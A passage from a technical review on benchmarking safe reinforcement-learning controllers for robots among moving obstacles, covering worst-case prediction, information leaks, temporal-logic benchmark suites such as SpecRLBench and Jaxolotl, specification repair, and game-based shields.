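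The area that the robot must avoid grows with the square of this distance. For an obstacle in the middle of the arena, this area is about 9 m² after 2 s, a tenth of the 92 m² available to the robot's centre. After 5 s it is 38 m², or about two fifths. After 10.5 s the obstacle could reach even the corners, so no position is certain to be safe. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes this worst-case propagation as a common strategy when the controller does not know how an obstacle will behave.

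In practice, the robot keeps observing its surroundings, and the distance one step after each observation is only 0.56 m. A controller can therefore make short plans and replace them constantly. Hu's filter accepts a plan only if it ends in a state that is safe to remain in, such as a standstill away from traffic. If no new plan passes this check, the robot keeps following the last plan that did.

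A limit on acceleration makes the region smaller at first. Hu draws a line from the obstacle's present position to where its present velocity would take it, and includes every point within about ½at² of that line, plus a small margin for sensor errors, where a is the acceleration limit. The obstacle must be both in this region and within the speed limit's circle. With a = 1 m/s² and a top speed of 0.6 m/s, the acceleration term is 0.125 m after half a second, while the circle's radius is 0.3 m. The two are equal when ½t² = 0.6t, at t = 1.2 s. From then on, the acceleration limit rules out nothing that the speed limit allows.

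This kind of caution can make a controller reach its goal less often. In a simulated crowd, Hu added a worst-case filter to NavRL, a learned navigation policy for quadrotors. The filter eliminated all 39 of the policy's collisions, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 95.5% to 83.1%.

### A policy that cannot see the obstacles

The controller receives the least information about the obstacles in an experiment with PandaReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves its tip to a goal. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, placed two upright pillars so that the straight line from the start to any goal crossed at least one of them. At every step, each pillar moved along one axis by a random amount between −5 and 5 mm, and it bounced back whenever it was 15 mm from its usual position. The policy received nine numbers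 giving the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the goal. It did not receive the pillars' current positions or their radius.

Hao trained every policy with pillars of radius 30 mm and tested it with radii of up to 55 mm. One group of policies received a penalty for contact only. Another also received a penalty that started 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grew as the tip came closer. Each group had 30 training runs, and Hao tested each resulting policy on 50 goals. The table gives the share of episodes in which the arm reached the goal without touching a pillar.

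| Pillar radius | With the distance penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% |

At the training radius the two groups are statistically indistinguishable, but policies with the distance penalty kept 47.9 mm from the pillars on average, and the others kept 9.6 mm. Since no policy could observe the radius, none changed its route for thicker pillars, and every extra millimetre of radius removed a millimetre of clearance. With the widest pillars, the policies with the distance penalty still had 22.9 mm of clearance. Their paths were about 19% longer.

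Two further tests help explain the failures. Hao trained new policies that received the pillars' positions and clearances but no distance penalty, and they did not collide significantly less often. Information about an obstacle is of little use to a learner if its reward doesn't encourage it to keep away. Multiplying the contact penalty by 25 or 50 did not reliably help either. At the largest radius, only one of ten runs with the 25-fold penalty and two of ten with the 50-fold penalty succeeded safely in at least half of their episodes.

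However, the arm's tip could pass through a pillar in this simulator and still reach the goal, with a penalty of only 0.2 for each step inside the pillar. This small penalty partly explains the steep fall in the last column.

The experiment is also a better test of unknown size than of unknown motion. The pillars returned to the same positions at the start of each episode, and a typical route took about ten steps. A random walk with these increments moves about 9 mm in that time, far less than the 47.9 mm clearance. Most importantly, the policy could learn these fixed starting positions without observing a pillar. Hao acknowledges this and notes that a policy that does not observe the obstacles would have no basis for avoiding them if the layout changed between episodes.

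### How knowledge leaks in

A fixed layout is one way a controller can learn information it is not supposed to have. The usual remedy is to draw new positions for each episode, as Guo and colleagues do for their coloured zones. In the arena, the designer should randomise the regions, the starting positions and the obstacle's place in its cycle. The designer should also evaluate the policy with random seeds that were not used in training, because otherwise it may meet the same obstacle routes again.

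A programmer who passes the simulator's whole internal state to the policy may also leak the obstacle's heading, its next waypoint or the time until it turns. Scoring labels can leak information too. If the policy uses the true labels to track its progress, it receives exact information about when it has entered a region, even if its own sensors are too poor to detect this. On a physical robot, that information has to come from a sensor, which makes errors.

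A simple check for leaks is to train a policy with the obstacle removed from its observations. If this blind policy avoids collisions about as well as one that observes the obstacle, the task does not require observing it. In Hao's results, for example, the blind policies with the distance penalty had no collisions at the training radius.

The hardest leak to notice occurs when obstacles behave the same way in training and testing. A policy trained against bouncing discs may learn that obstacles never stop, and testing it against the same kind of bouncing discs cannot reveal this. Testing it with obstacle motions, speeds and numbers that were absent from training can reveal the problem.

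Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, ran such a test in a square arena with a series of goals. They trained three kinds of neural network to imitate the same scripted driver among 10 moving obstacles, then tested them with either more obstacles or faster ones.

| Collisions per minute | Priority field | Transformer | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 obstacles, training speed | 0.20 | 0.23 | 5.05 |
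| 50 obstacles, training speed | 7.90 | 16.45 | 57.38 |
| 10 obstacles, four times the speed | 6.30 | 7.00 | 11.50 |

The priority field, a network that scores each direction of movement by its threats and its alignment with the goal, was no safer than the transformer under training conditions, but with 50 obstacles it had half as many collisions as the transformer. A benchmark that varied only speed would have missed this difference, because the two were about equally safe at the higher speed. Measuring only goals reached would also have been misleading. At four times the speed, the priority field's goals per minute rose slightly, from 61 to 66, while its collisions rose about thirtyfold.

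In the arena, a designer could train policies with a disc that bounces at up to 0.4 m/s, then run separate tests with one that bounces at 0.6 m/s, one that changes heading at random and one that pursues the robot. All of these discs stay within the declared limit, so a controller with a valid proof should avoid contact in every case. A disc that moves at 0.8 m/s would break the proof's assumption, so the benchmark should report those runs separately.

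### Tasks that nobody can guarantee

Even with perfect sensors and a correct speed limit, the arena's task has no guaranteed solution. Suppose again that blue is a circle with a radius of 0.5 m. An obstacle parked at its centre touches any robot whose centre is within 0.5 m of that point, so the robot cannot be in blue without a collision. If the obstacle stays there, the robot can only collide or wait until the episode times out.

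A larger blue region doesn't necessarily help the robot get in, because the obstacle, though slower, can always stay between the robot and the region's centre. If the region's radius is R metres, a robot driving around the outside at 1 m/s circles the centre at no more than 1/R radians per second. An obstacle moving at 0.6 m/s can match that rate by staying 0.6R m from the centre, since 0.6/(0.6R) = 1/R. When the robot reaches the edge, the two discs' centres are 0.4R m apart, so the discs touch if R is 1.25 m or less.

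Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe synthesis programs that treat unpredictable outcomes as an opponent's moves and look for a strategy that wins against all of them. The search may fail because the task is impossible, the assumptions are too pessimistic or the method misses solutions that exist. Tumova and colleagues list several responses, including revising the specification, adding assumptions and giving the robot new skills.

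The most direct of these is to assume more about the obstacle. The specification then becomes an implication: if the obstacle behaves as assumed, the robot completes the task safely. Hu needs such an assumption because several obstacles can surround a robot no matter how well it plans. One version of the proof assumes that obstacles do not run into a stopped robot, and the other assumes that there is a zone traffic never enters.

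For the arena, assuming that "the obstacle leaves blue again and again" is not enough. The obstacle could return one step later, when the robot has moved only 0.1 m, and a robot waiting 1.5 m outside blue needs at least 15 clear steps. No finite run can refute this assumption either, so the benchmark needs a version with time limits, such as "the obstacle never stays within 2 m of blue for more than 10 s, and then keeps away for at least 5 s". A game solver would still have to check whether the robot can always win under that version, since the obstacle might block the robot's path to blue instead.

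The robot can also satisfy such an implication vacuously, by making the assumption fail. Suppose the obstacle stops whenever the robot is within 1.5 m. If the robot waits 1 m from an obstacle that is in the blue region, the obstacle stays there indefinitely. The assumption then fails, so the formula is satisfied even though the robot never visits the blue region. A benchmark should report how often the assumption failed and count those episodes separately.

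A designer can also check whether each episode is winnable. This is easy when the obstacle doesn't react, because the program can generate the obstacle's whole route in advance and search for a safe path through space and time. On a grid with 0.1 m spacing, the arena has about 19 million combinations of position, step and automaton state, which an ordinary computer can search. If the search finds a path, a controller with perfect foresight could win. A real controller lacks that foresight, so the share of winnable episodes is an upper limit on its score, not a fair target. If the search finds no path, a finer grid may still reveal a narrow gap.

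A designer who discards unwinnable episodes should report how many there were, because discarding them also removes the most obstructive obstacles. If an obstacle's route depends on what the robot does, identifying these episodes requires a game solver.

Simpler checks can also be useful. Hao rejected goals that were too close to a pillar and did not increase the pillars' radius beyond 55 mm, because the gap between them closes at about 62 mm. Hao also ran a conventional planner that knew the pillars' positions and radius. It never collided and reached 90% of the goals. It also reached 90% with obstacle avoidance switched off, so the pillars did not cause its missed goals.

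### Repairing the specification

The remaining option is to change the specification when the obstacle breaks an assumption. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) automates this for shields. GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank 1") is a restricted form of LTL in which a list of assumptions about the environment implies a list of guarantees by the system. Each list may contain starting conditions, rules for every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. A specification is *realizable* if some strategy meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. Checking realizability and building the strategy takes polynomial time, whereas full LTL can require doubly exponential time.

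Repair begins when a monitor detects a broken assumption. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what just happened. A synthesis program then checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they are not, it produces a strategy the environment could use to force a violation, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees as well. Finally, the synthesis program builds a new shield.

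Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable, is consistent with the observed run, and requires no more of either side than the old one did. The theorem does not specify which guarantee is weakened, so a designer who wants to keep "never touch" through every repair has to protect it explicitly.

The main example is a mine pump that must run after the water is high and stay off after methane appears. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the requirements conflict, so the repaired specification requires pumping only if there is no methane.

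The researchers also wanted high water always to be cleared eventually. They couldn't guarantee this, because methane could remain forever, much as the obstacle can remain on blue, so they assumed that methane is repeatedly absent for two steps in a row. Two steps are needed because the water is only sure to fall after two consecutive steps of pumping. The obstacle has to stay off blue long enough for the same reason.

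In tests where methane and high water did coincide, the learner with the repairing shield met the repaired guarantees in every run. A fixed shield that enforced both original requirements had been perfect in training but failed completely. Two standard methods that train a policy to limit its expected violations fell from 100% success to 1%. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also succeeded every time, but its average reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the repairing shield.

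The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The original specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but during evaluation it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the oxygen requirement and weakened the goals of reaching divers when this was no longer safe. The submarine never ran out of oxygen in these tests, while fixed shields based on the original assumption succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

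Neither test involves a moving obstacle in continuous space. The method needs a finite set of discrete states, and Georgescu and colleagues name continuous dynamics as a limitation. Timing is also a difficulty in the arena, because the monitor reacts only after an assumption has failed. If an obstacle next to the robot suddenly exceeds its speed limit, the two may collide before the new shield is ready. Repair suits slower failures, such as an obstacle that stays on blue longer than expected. The new specification could then keep "never touch" and require a visit to blue only once blue is clear.

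A benchmark that allows repair should score each run against both the original formula and the repaired one. Otherwise, a controller that stops trying to reach blue as soon as it finds an obstacle there gets the same score as one that waits for a gap and completes the task.

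## Choosing an existing environment suite

Existing suites supply robots, physics and sensors, so few researchers need to build an environment from scratch. The choice depends on which missing part would be easiest to add. SpecRLBench is the closest starting point for tasks written in LTL, because its zones can move. Safety-Gymnasium has solid moving obstacles but no temporal logic formulas. The suites that come with a provably safe controller all express the goal as an ordinary reward or cost.

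*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym, OpenAI's earlier set of navigation tasks, with more robots, richer camera input and a library of 16 learning algorithms. *GUARD* (2023) is a similar suite with eight kinds of safety constraint and eight algorithms. The safe-control-gym suite concentrates on the robot's own dynamics and, according to Ji and colleagues, lets users set constraints and disturb the robot's inputs, state and inertia. In human-robot gym, a robot arm works beside a simulated person who replays recorded movements, and a shield protects the person.

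| Suite | Task written as | Obstacle motion | What the controller observes | Robots | Controller with a guarantee | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRLBench | LTL | Zones can move | Grid map, LiDAR, distance and direction, or images | Grid agent, point, car, ant, arm | No | Success, violation, neither |
| Jaxolotl | LTL | None | Grid map, LiDAR, or distance and direction | Grid agent, point, arm | No | Success, accepting cycles |
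| Safety-Gymnasium | Reward and costs | "Gremlins" follow a set path in some tasks | LiDAR or images | Point, cars, legged robots, hands | No | Reward, cost |
| GUARD | Reward and costs | Some obstacle types move | LiDAR-style readings | Several, including a drone | No | Reward, cost |
| safe-control-gym | Reward or cost, with constraints | None; disturbances act on the robot | The robot's state | Cart-pole, quadrotor | Yes | Task performance, constraint violations |
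| human-robot gym | Reward | Recorded human motion | Positions of robot and person | Arms | Yes | Reward, success |
| MiniGridSafe | Safety formula, goal as reward | Patrolling adversary | The grid | Grid agent | Yes | Reward, safety violations |

The three suites marked "yes" guarantee different things. The certified controllers in safe-control-gym keep the robot's own state within limits, in scenes where nothing else moves. The shield in human-robot gym stops the arm before the person could reach it, which is closer to passive safety than to the arena's "never touch" requirement. MiniGridSafe's proofs cover an adversary, but only on a grid.

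Environments with the same name or a similar task can differ between suites. SpecRLBench and Jaxolotl both include an environment called ZoneEnv, but in Jaxolotl, Jackermeier and colleagues replaced the original robot with a simpler point mass, and the zones never overlap. Both suites also include a robot arm that visits coloured regions. The DeepLTL method completed 95% to 98% of the arm tasks in SpecRLBench but only 51% in Jaxolotl, which uses eight colours instead of four and longer formulas. Papers therefore need to report the suite, its version and every changed setting with each score.

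### What SpecRLBench contains

Guo and colleagues made 19 environment variants by changing the robot, the sensors and the surroundings in three basic worlds. LetterWorld is a small grid with 12 letters, each in two places, where the agent has 75 steps to visit some letters and avoid others. ZoneEnv is a walled plane with coloured regions, and its episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Its robot can be a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged "ant". The third world puts coloured regions in the space around a robot arm. The formula constrains only the gripper in the easier mode, and the rest of the arm as well in the harder mode.

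Since the default reward is zero, anyone who adds a new method should either report its training reward or retrain the older methods with the same reward.

The formulas for finite tasks come in three families. Reach-only formulas nest "eventually", as in F(blue ∧ F green). Reach-avoid formulas nest "until" and have the shape of the arena's formula. Mixed formulas combine the two. The infinite tasks each include an "always avoid" part, along with one of these three demands:

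- **Response:** whenever the robot visits one region, it must later visit another, as in G(blue → F green).
- **Recurrence:** the robot must visit several regions again and again, as in G F blue ∧ G F green.
- **Persistence:** the robot must eventually enter a region and stay there, as in F G yellow.

### Five ways to give a policy a formula

Training a separate policy for each formula would take a lot of computation, so all five compared methods train one policy and then apply it to formulas that may not have appeared in training. The methods differ in how much of the task the policy receives.

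| Method | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | A graph of the formula that remains after each step's progression |
| RAD-embeddings | A list of numbers that represents the task's automaton |
| DeepLTL | The sequence of regions still to reach, with those to avoid at each stage |
| GCRL-LTL | One region to reach, which a separate planner chooses |
| GenZ-LTL | The next region to reach and the regions to avoid on the way |

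The designers of SpecRLBench also designed its best-scoring method, GenZ-LTL, which Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) had already introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time*. This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and Jaxolotl provides some. Jackermeier and colleagues measured success rates of 99% to 100% for GenZ-LTL in the three Jaxolotl environments where its usual set-up works, even though Jackermeier, the first author, also developed a competing method, DeepLTL.

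### Results with fixed zones

Guo and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and ran 100 evaluation trajectories per seed. "Familiar" formulas come from the distribution used in training, and "unfamiliar" ones do not. These are the results in ZoneEnv:

| Method | Familiar: success | Familiar: violation | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: violation | Unfamiliar: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
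| LTL2Action | 58% | 21% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 9% | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 6% | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 9% | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 96% | 1% | 3% |

On unfamiliar formulas, the success rate of every method except GenZ-LTL falls by at least 13 percentage points. GCRL-LTL's falls by 22 points, but its violation rate rises by only two, so nearly all of its extra failures are timeouts. Its successful runs took 726 steps on average and episodes end at 1,000, so its slower runs probably ran out of time.

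Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the formulas' novelty, but the unfamiliar formulas are also longer. Many familiar ones require two or three visits, while the unfamiliar ones require up to five or six. GenZ-LTL, which considers only the next visit, needed an average of 253 steps on familiar tasks and 499 on unfamiliar ones. If a task is twice as long and each half carries the same risk as the shorter task, a violation rate of 9% becomes 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17%, 6% becomes 12%, and 21% becomes 38%. The measured rates on unfamiliar formulas are mostly close to these or lower. Longer exposure could therefore explain most of the rise in violations, and a benchmark meant to measure the effect of novelty should compare formulas of equal length.

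Results on the arm were similar, with smaller losses. GenZ-LTL completed essentially every task with no recorded violations. From familiar to unfamiliar tasks, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 98% to 95%, and GCRL-LTL's violation rate rose from 10% to 17%. LTL2Action completed none of the unfamiliar tasks and committed violations in 53% of them. In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL completed 98% of familiar and 94% of unfamiliar tasks, with no recorded violations.

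Only three of the methods took part in the infinite-horizon tests. LTL2Action needs a formula that some finite run can satisfy, and the automata behind RAD-embeddings have the same limit. The violation rates in ZoneEnv were:

| Demand | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% |

These rates look far worse than those for finite tasks, but the episodes were also far longer. In the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues ran infinite tasks for ten times the training length, or 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. SpecRLBench's episodes must have been about as long, because GenZ-LTL's average count on persistence tasks was 8,042 steps. DeepLTL violated 9% of the familiar finite tasks, which took about 273 steps when it succeeded. On response tasks it had 3.6 times as many violations in roughly 30 times as many steps,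 so its risk per step was lower.

A likely explanation is that the zones did not move. Once the robot has found a safe loop between blue and green, it can repeat it until the episode ends. A moving obstacle would remove this advantage, so the long-run figures for fixed zones probably make long-term safety look easier than it would be in the arena.

### Reading the moving zones as an obstacle test

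When Guo and colleagues ran the familiar formulas with moving zones, success fell and violations rose. They chart the sizes of these changes but discuss only their direction. They also do not describe the zones' movement rule or speed, so a researcher who wants to declare a speed limit has to get both from the code.

The fall in success is hard to interpret, because a zone in SpecRLBench is not an obstacle in the arena's sense. It is a region that makes a proposition true while the robot is inside it, and the formula determines whether that is good or bad. One of the familiar formulas is

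¬(green ∨ magenta) U (blue ∧ F(magenta ∧ (¬yellow U green))).

The green and magenta zones are forbidden until the robot reaches the blue one, and then both become goals. When all the zones move, the robot has to chase some and avoid others, and the success rate falls if it does either badly. The violation rate measures avoidance better, but it also depends on the chase, because a robot that spends longer following its target spends longer among the zones it must avoid.

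The policies also lacked information about how the zones were moving. The networks that Guo and colleagues describe keep no memory of earlier LiDAR readings, and a single reading does not show whether a zone is approaching or leaving. Some of the fall may therefore come from this missing information rather than from how the methods handle formulas. A version of each policy that receives the last two or three readings would test this.

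A more careful set-up removes most of these problems. Suppose the researcher keeps the blue and green zones still, lets a single magenta zone move, and gives it a radius of 0.5 m, the distance at which the arena's discs touch. Since the simulator checks the robot's position against each region, "magenta" then means the same as "hit", and the arena's formula becomes

¬magenta U (blue ∧ (¬magenta U (green ∧ ¬magenta))).

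Magenta is never a goal in this formula, so a change in the violation rate now reflects the moving obstacle. The robot can still drive through the zone without meeting any physical resistance, but this doesn't matter if the episode ends at first contact.

SpecRLBench also has a variant with several robots in one scene, each of which can detect the others' positions. A second robot with its own policy would make a realistic unmodelled obstacle, but the reported experiments ignore collisions between robots. When each robot had its own goals, GenZ-LTL completed 80% of tasks and violated 6%, and neither figure accounts for collisions. To test obstacle avoidance with this variant, a researcher would have to add a proposition that holds when two robots touch and a formula that forbids contact.

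### How GenZ-LTL treats safety

GenZ-LTL first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. It then searches for every route from the automaton's current state to acceptance. Labels that advance along one of these routes become candidates to reach, and labels that lead off all of them become labels to avoid. In the arena, the first subgoal is "reach blue, avoid hit", and the second is "reach green, avoid hit".

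During training, the learner receives one random subgoal at a time instead of a whole formula. It gets another each time it succeeds, until it enters a forbidden region or time runs out. A long or unusual formula is therefore not out of distribution for the policy, which acts only on the next subgoal.

The method's treatment of safety depends on a function h(s) that is positive when state s is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. From each state, a second network estimates

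V(s) = max over t of h(sₜ),

the worst value of h that the policy will encounter from there on. In the arena, h could be 0.5 m minus the distance between the discs' centres. If the closest approach ahead is 0.62 m, V is −0.12, and if the discs will overlap by 2 cm at any moment, V is +0.02. A sum of penalties lets many good steps make up for one collision, but a maximum does not.

In the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues seek the highest reward among policies that keep V at or below zero, wherever such a policy exists. In states where a violation is unavoidable, they aim to make it as small as possible. Because the two kinds of state cannot be told apart in advance, a third network assigns each state a weight λ(s), which grows where the constraint looks likely to fail. The policy maximises its expected reward minus λ(s) times the estimated violation. In effect, the program learns the size of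 the collision penalty for each state, so the designer does not have to guess one value for all of them.

Guo and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but the term applies to the training objective, and they prove no safety theorem for the resulting policy. The networks estimate V from experience, and training balances the constraint against reward over sampled states, so errors in particular states remain possible. Over long episodes, such errors lead to the violation rates of 4% to 5% on infinite tasks in ZoneEnv.

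The low violation rates are due partly to the constraint and partly to a change in the observations. ZoneEnv normally gives the policy a separate LiDAR reading for each colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with one reading for the colour to reach and one for all the colours to avoid. The second reading keeps the nearest forbidden zone in each direction. The policy then only has to learn to approach one kind of zone and avoid another, whatever their colours.

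To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues placed a forbidden region between the robot and its target, then compared DeepLTL with two versions of GenZ-LTL, one with the simplified readings and one without. The version without them was already safer than DeepLTL, and adding them improved it further. This is fair evidence that both parts help. However, the test cannot show how much each part contributes, because DeepLTL also differs from GenZ-LTL by planning whole sequences, and no version used the simplified readings without the constraint.

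GenZ-LTL's subgoal timeout would also matter in the arena. If the agent does not reach a subgoal within a set time, it switches to an alternative that the formula allows. Guo and colleagues tested this with the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), in a layout where blue and green did not overlap. The other methods tended to get stuck on the impossible option, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta. An obstacle parked on blue creates a similar deadlock, but the arena's formula has no alternative. With moving zones, switching can also be a mistake, since blue and green might overlap a few seconds later.

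The low violation rates come mainly from experiments with fixed zones, and the estimate of V is reliable only for the kinds of motion in the training data. A network trained only on stationary zones would learn that it is safe to wait 10 cm outside one, but a zone moving at 0.6 m/s could reach the robot in less than 0.2 s. Anyone who uses GenZ-LTL for the arena should train it with moving obstacles and include their velocity or recent positions in the reading.

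### What Jaxolotl adds

Jaxolotl makes careful comparison much faster. Jackermeier and colleagues rewrote the environments and six methods so that training runs entirely on a graphics processor. On one desktop computer, they trained ten GenZ-LTL policies in 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code. This speed makes it practical to train the many policies per method that the suite's protocol requires.

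Its four main environments are LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, the robot arm and Warehouse, where a robot carries vases and crates between regions. The methods include LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and two newer ones, SemLTL and StructLTL, but not RAD-embeddings. SemLTL gives the policy a description of what the current automaton state means, and StructLTL gives it a sequence of logical conditions to meet and avoid. StructLTL had the highest success rate in Warehouse, at 96%. GenZ-LTL reached 84% there without its simplified readings, which it could not use in that environment.

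The published scores do not separate violations from timeouts, so researchers who want to use Jaxolotl for safety should record the automaton's rejecting states as a separate outcome.

#### Planning ahead

Choices that look equally good for the next subgoal may not be equally good for the whole task. In a minimal example by Jackermeier and colleagues, the agent must choose one of two conveyor belts at its first step and can't turn back. Both belts pass the same early goals in the same order, but each leads to only one of the two possible final goals, so the right choice depends on the end of the formula.

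GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded in 50% of these tasks whenever there was more than one goal, the same rate as an agent that always takes the same belt. Their policies receive only the current subgoal, which both belts lead to. The methods that receive the full task generally kept high success rates with up to 32 goals.

In a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone deletes every green zone, StructLTL succeeded in 92.7% of tasks, DeepLTL in 83.6%, GenZ-LTL in 70.0%, SemLTL in 67.5% and GCRL-LTL in 66.9%. SemLTL did poorly even though its policy receives the full task, so a policy given this information may not learn to use it. In a harder conveyor world, where the agent also had to explore before earning any reward, all the methods that can plan ahead performed much worse as the number of goals grew.

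This is the main objection to choosing GenZ-LTL for the arena on its violation rates alone. Suppose blue lies in a corner and the obstacle is approaching it. A policy based only on "reach blue without contact" may get there in time but then have no way out towards green. The estimate of V accounts for future collisions, but the next subgoal is random during training, so the policy cannot favour the side of blue from which green is easiest to reach. Jaxolotl's tests have no moving obstacles, so how much this weakness would affect performance in the arena remains unmeasured.

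#### More propositions

Jackermeier and colleagues also trained the arm with increasing numbers of coloured regions, testing it on the same formulas each time. Every method got worse as the number grew, except GenZ-LTL with its simplified readings. GCRL-LTL and the version of GenZ-LTL without those readings had lost most of their success by 11 propositions. StructLTL was the strongest of the general methods up to nine, then fell sharply. The researchers think performance drops because the policy has to learn which part of its observation belongs to each proposition, and methods that plan ahead must also handle an exponentially growing number of possible sequences.

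This affects how a designer should label obstacles. If ten obstacles each have their own proposition, from "hit 1" to "hit 10", a learner may fail because there are too many labels, regardless of how the obstacles behave. The arena's task never depends on which obstacle the robot touches, so one "hit" proposition for all of them is enough. The program can still log which obstacle the robot touched.

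### Adapting a general safety suite

Safety-Gymnasium is the best candidate among the general suites here because its moving obstacles, called gremlins, are solid and users can change how they move. Its Button tasks are the right ones. According to the *Button* documentation, the robot must press whichever of four buttons is the current goal. Level 1 adds four gremlins and four fixed hazards in an area 3 m across, and level 2 has six gremlins and eight hazards in a slightly larger area. The Goal tasks are less suitable because Safety-Gymnasium lists hazards and vases for them but no gremlins.

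The suite defines safety differently from the arena. Ji and colleagues use a constrained MDP, in which the policy must collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected discounted cost below a threshold. If each step of contact costs 1 and the threshold is 10, a policy that briefly touches a gremlin in every episode easily meets the constraint, but its violation rate in the arena would be 100%. Even CPO, the supplied algorithm with a theoretical guarantee, is proven only to nearly satisfy this average constraint, and its approximations can occasionally produce bad updates.

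Three additions would turn a Button task into a version of the arena.

A small program around the simulator has to output the label "blue" or "green" when the robot presses the matching button, and "hit" when it touches any gremlin. It should calculate these labels from positions and contacts instead of the cost signal, because Safety-Gymnasium stops counting button costs for ten steps after each correct press. Labels based on those costs would miss a wrong press during that time.

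The program also needs a formula monitor that runs the arena's automaton, adds its state to the observation and records whether each episode ends in success, violation or timeout. The built-in goal sensor has to be removed because it always points to the next button, so the policy doesn't need to remember the order. The built-in reward for approaching the current goal also has to be removed, unless every method receives it. The episode should end at the first contact, since a collision can push a gremlin off its path and change what happens afterwards.

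**Obstacle motions not seen in training.** In the standard tasks, each gremlin is a fixed-path obstacle that moves in a small circle. Users can redefine an object's movement, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation, so a researcher can reserve some kinds of motion for testing, as in the arena. The policy should receive the same kind of sensor reading in training and testing. The standard LiDAR reports how near the closest gremlin is in each of 16 directions, up to 3 m away, but not its velocity. A controller whose proof needs exact positions would have to get them from the simulator, and the other methods should then get them too.

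This approach has worked before: ZoneEnv began as an adaptation of Safety Gym, with coloured regions and labels added. SpecRLBench already has the labels and the propositions for a monitor to read, so the remaining work is to give the moving zones a documented speed limit and several rules of motion. GUARD needs all three additions. In human-robot gym, the recordings provide the unfamiliar motions if the researcher reserves some of them for testing. The researcher then has to write only the labels and the monitor.

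## Testing controllers that rely on an assumed limit on obstacle motion

A controller that knows only an obstacle's top speed can be proved safe, as long as the obstacle never exceeds that speed. Benchmark runs that keep the obstacle within the limit mainly check that the programmers implemented the controller as the proof requires. Runs where the obstacle moves faster measure how much safety the robot loses when the assumption fails.

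### Treating the obstacle as an opponent

A program can compute a shield in a grid world by treating the obstacle as an opponent in a game. Pranger and Könighofer do this with TempestPy, a Python library that connects their shield-building software to standard reinforcement learning code.

The program starts from a finite model of the game. Each state records the agent's cell, the adversary's cell and whose turn it is, and omits anything that cannot affect safety. The player whose turn it is chooses a move, though chance may affect where the move ends, as on a slippery tile.

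From this model the program calculates V(s), the probability that the adversary ever catches the agent from state s if the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary as dangerously as possible. If no moves are random, V is either 0 or 1, and a simple backward calculation finds it:

1. Mark every state in which the adversary has caught the agent.
2. Mark every state where it is the adversary's turn and at least one of its moves leads to a marked state.
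3. Mark every state where it is the agent's turn and all of its moves lead to marked states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they mark nothing new.

V is 1 in the marked states and 0 in the others. This calculation can rule out a move long before any contact. In a dead-end corridor one cell wide, an adversary that follows the agent in can always catch it, however long the corridor is, so the program marks every state in which the adversary has followed the agent in. The shield then stops the agent from entering whenever the adversary could reach the entrance before the agent could get back out.

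With random moves, V can take any value from 0 to 1. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average of V over the states s′ that may follow:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

If an action leads to a safe cell with probability 0.9 and to certain capture with probability 0.1, its risk is 0.1. The user chooses a threshold δ, and the shield permits an action only if its risk is at most δ. If every action's risk exceeds δ, the shield permits those with the lowest risk.

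A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. This requires a learning algorithm that can accept such a list. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is too risky. The replacement can be the safest action available, the safe action that the agent values most, or a fixed action such as braking. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections can bias what the agent learns.

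The threshold δ limits the risk of each choice, but these risks can add up over an episode. If an agent makes 100 choices that each carry an immediate 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. With δ = 0 and no time limit on the safety property, risk cannot build up, because every permitted action leads to a state where another zero-risk action exists.

TempestPy can also compute the risk over a limited number of steps, which is usually easier but can miss a trap. With a horizon of 15 steps, a shield would let the agent enter the dead-end corridor if the adversary needed more than 15 steps to catch it.

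### The adversary experiment

In MiniGridSafe, a user programs an adversary as a list of tasks, such as going to a cell, moving at random, waiting or following the agent. Pranger and Könighofer tested an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 when the adversary caught it and −0.01 for every step, so waiting for 100 steps brought the same total penalty as one capture. They trained five agents with a shield at δ = 0 and five without one.

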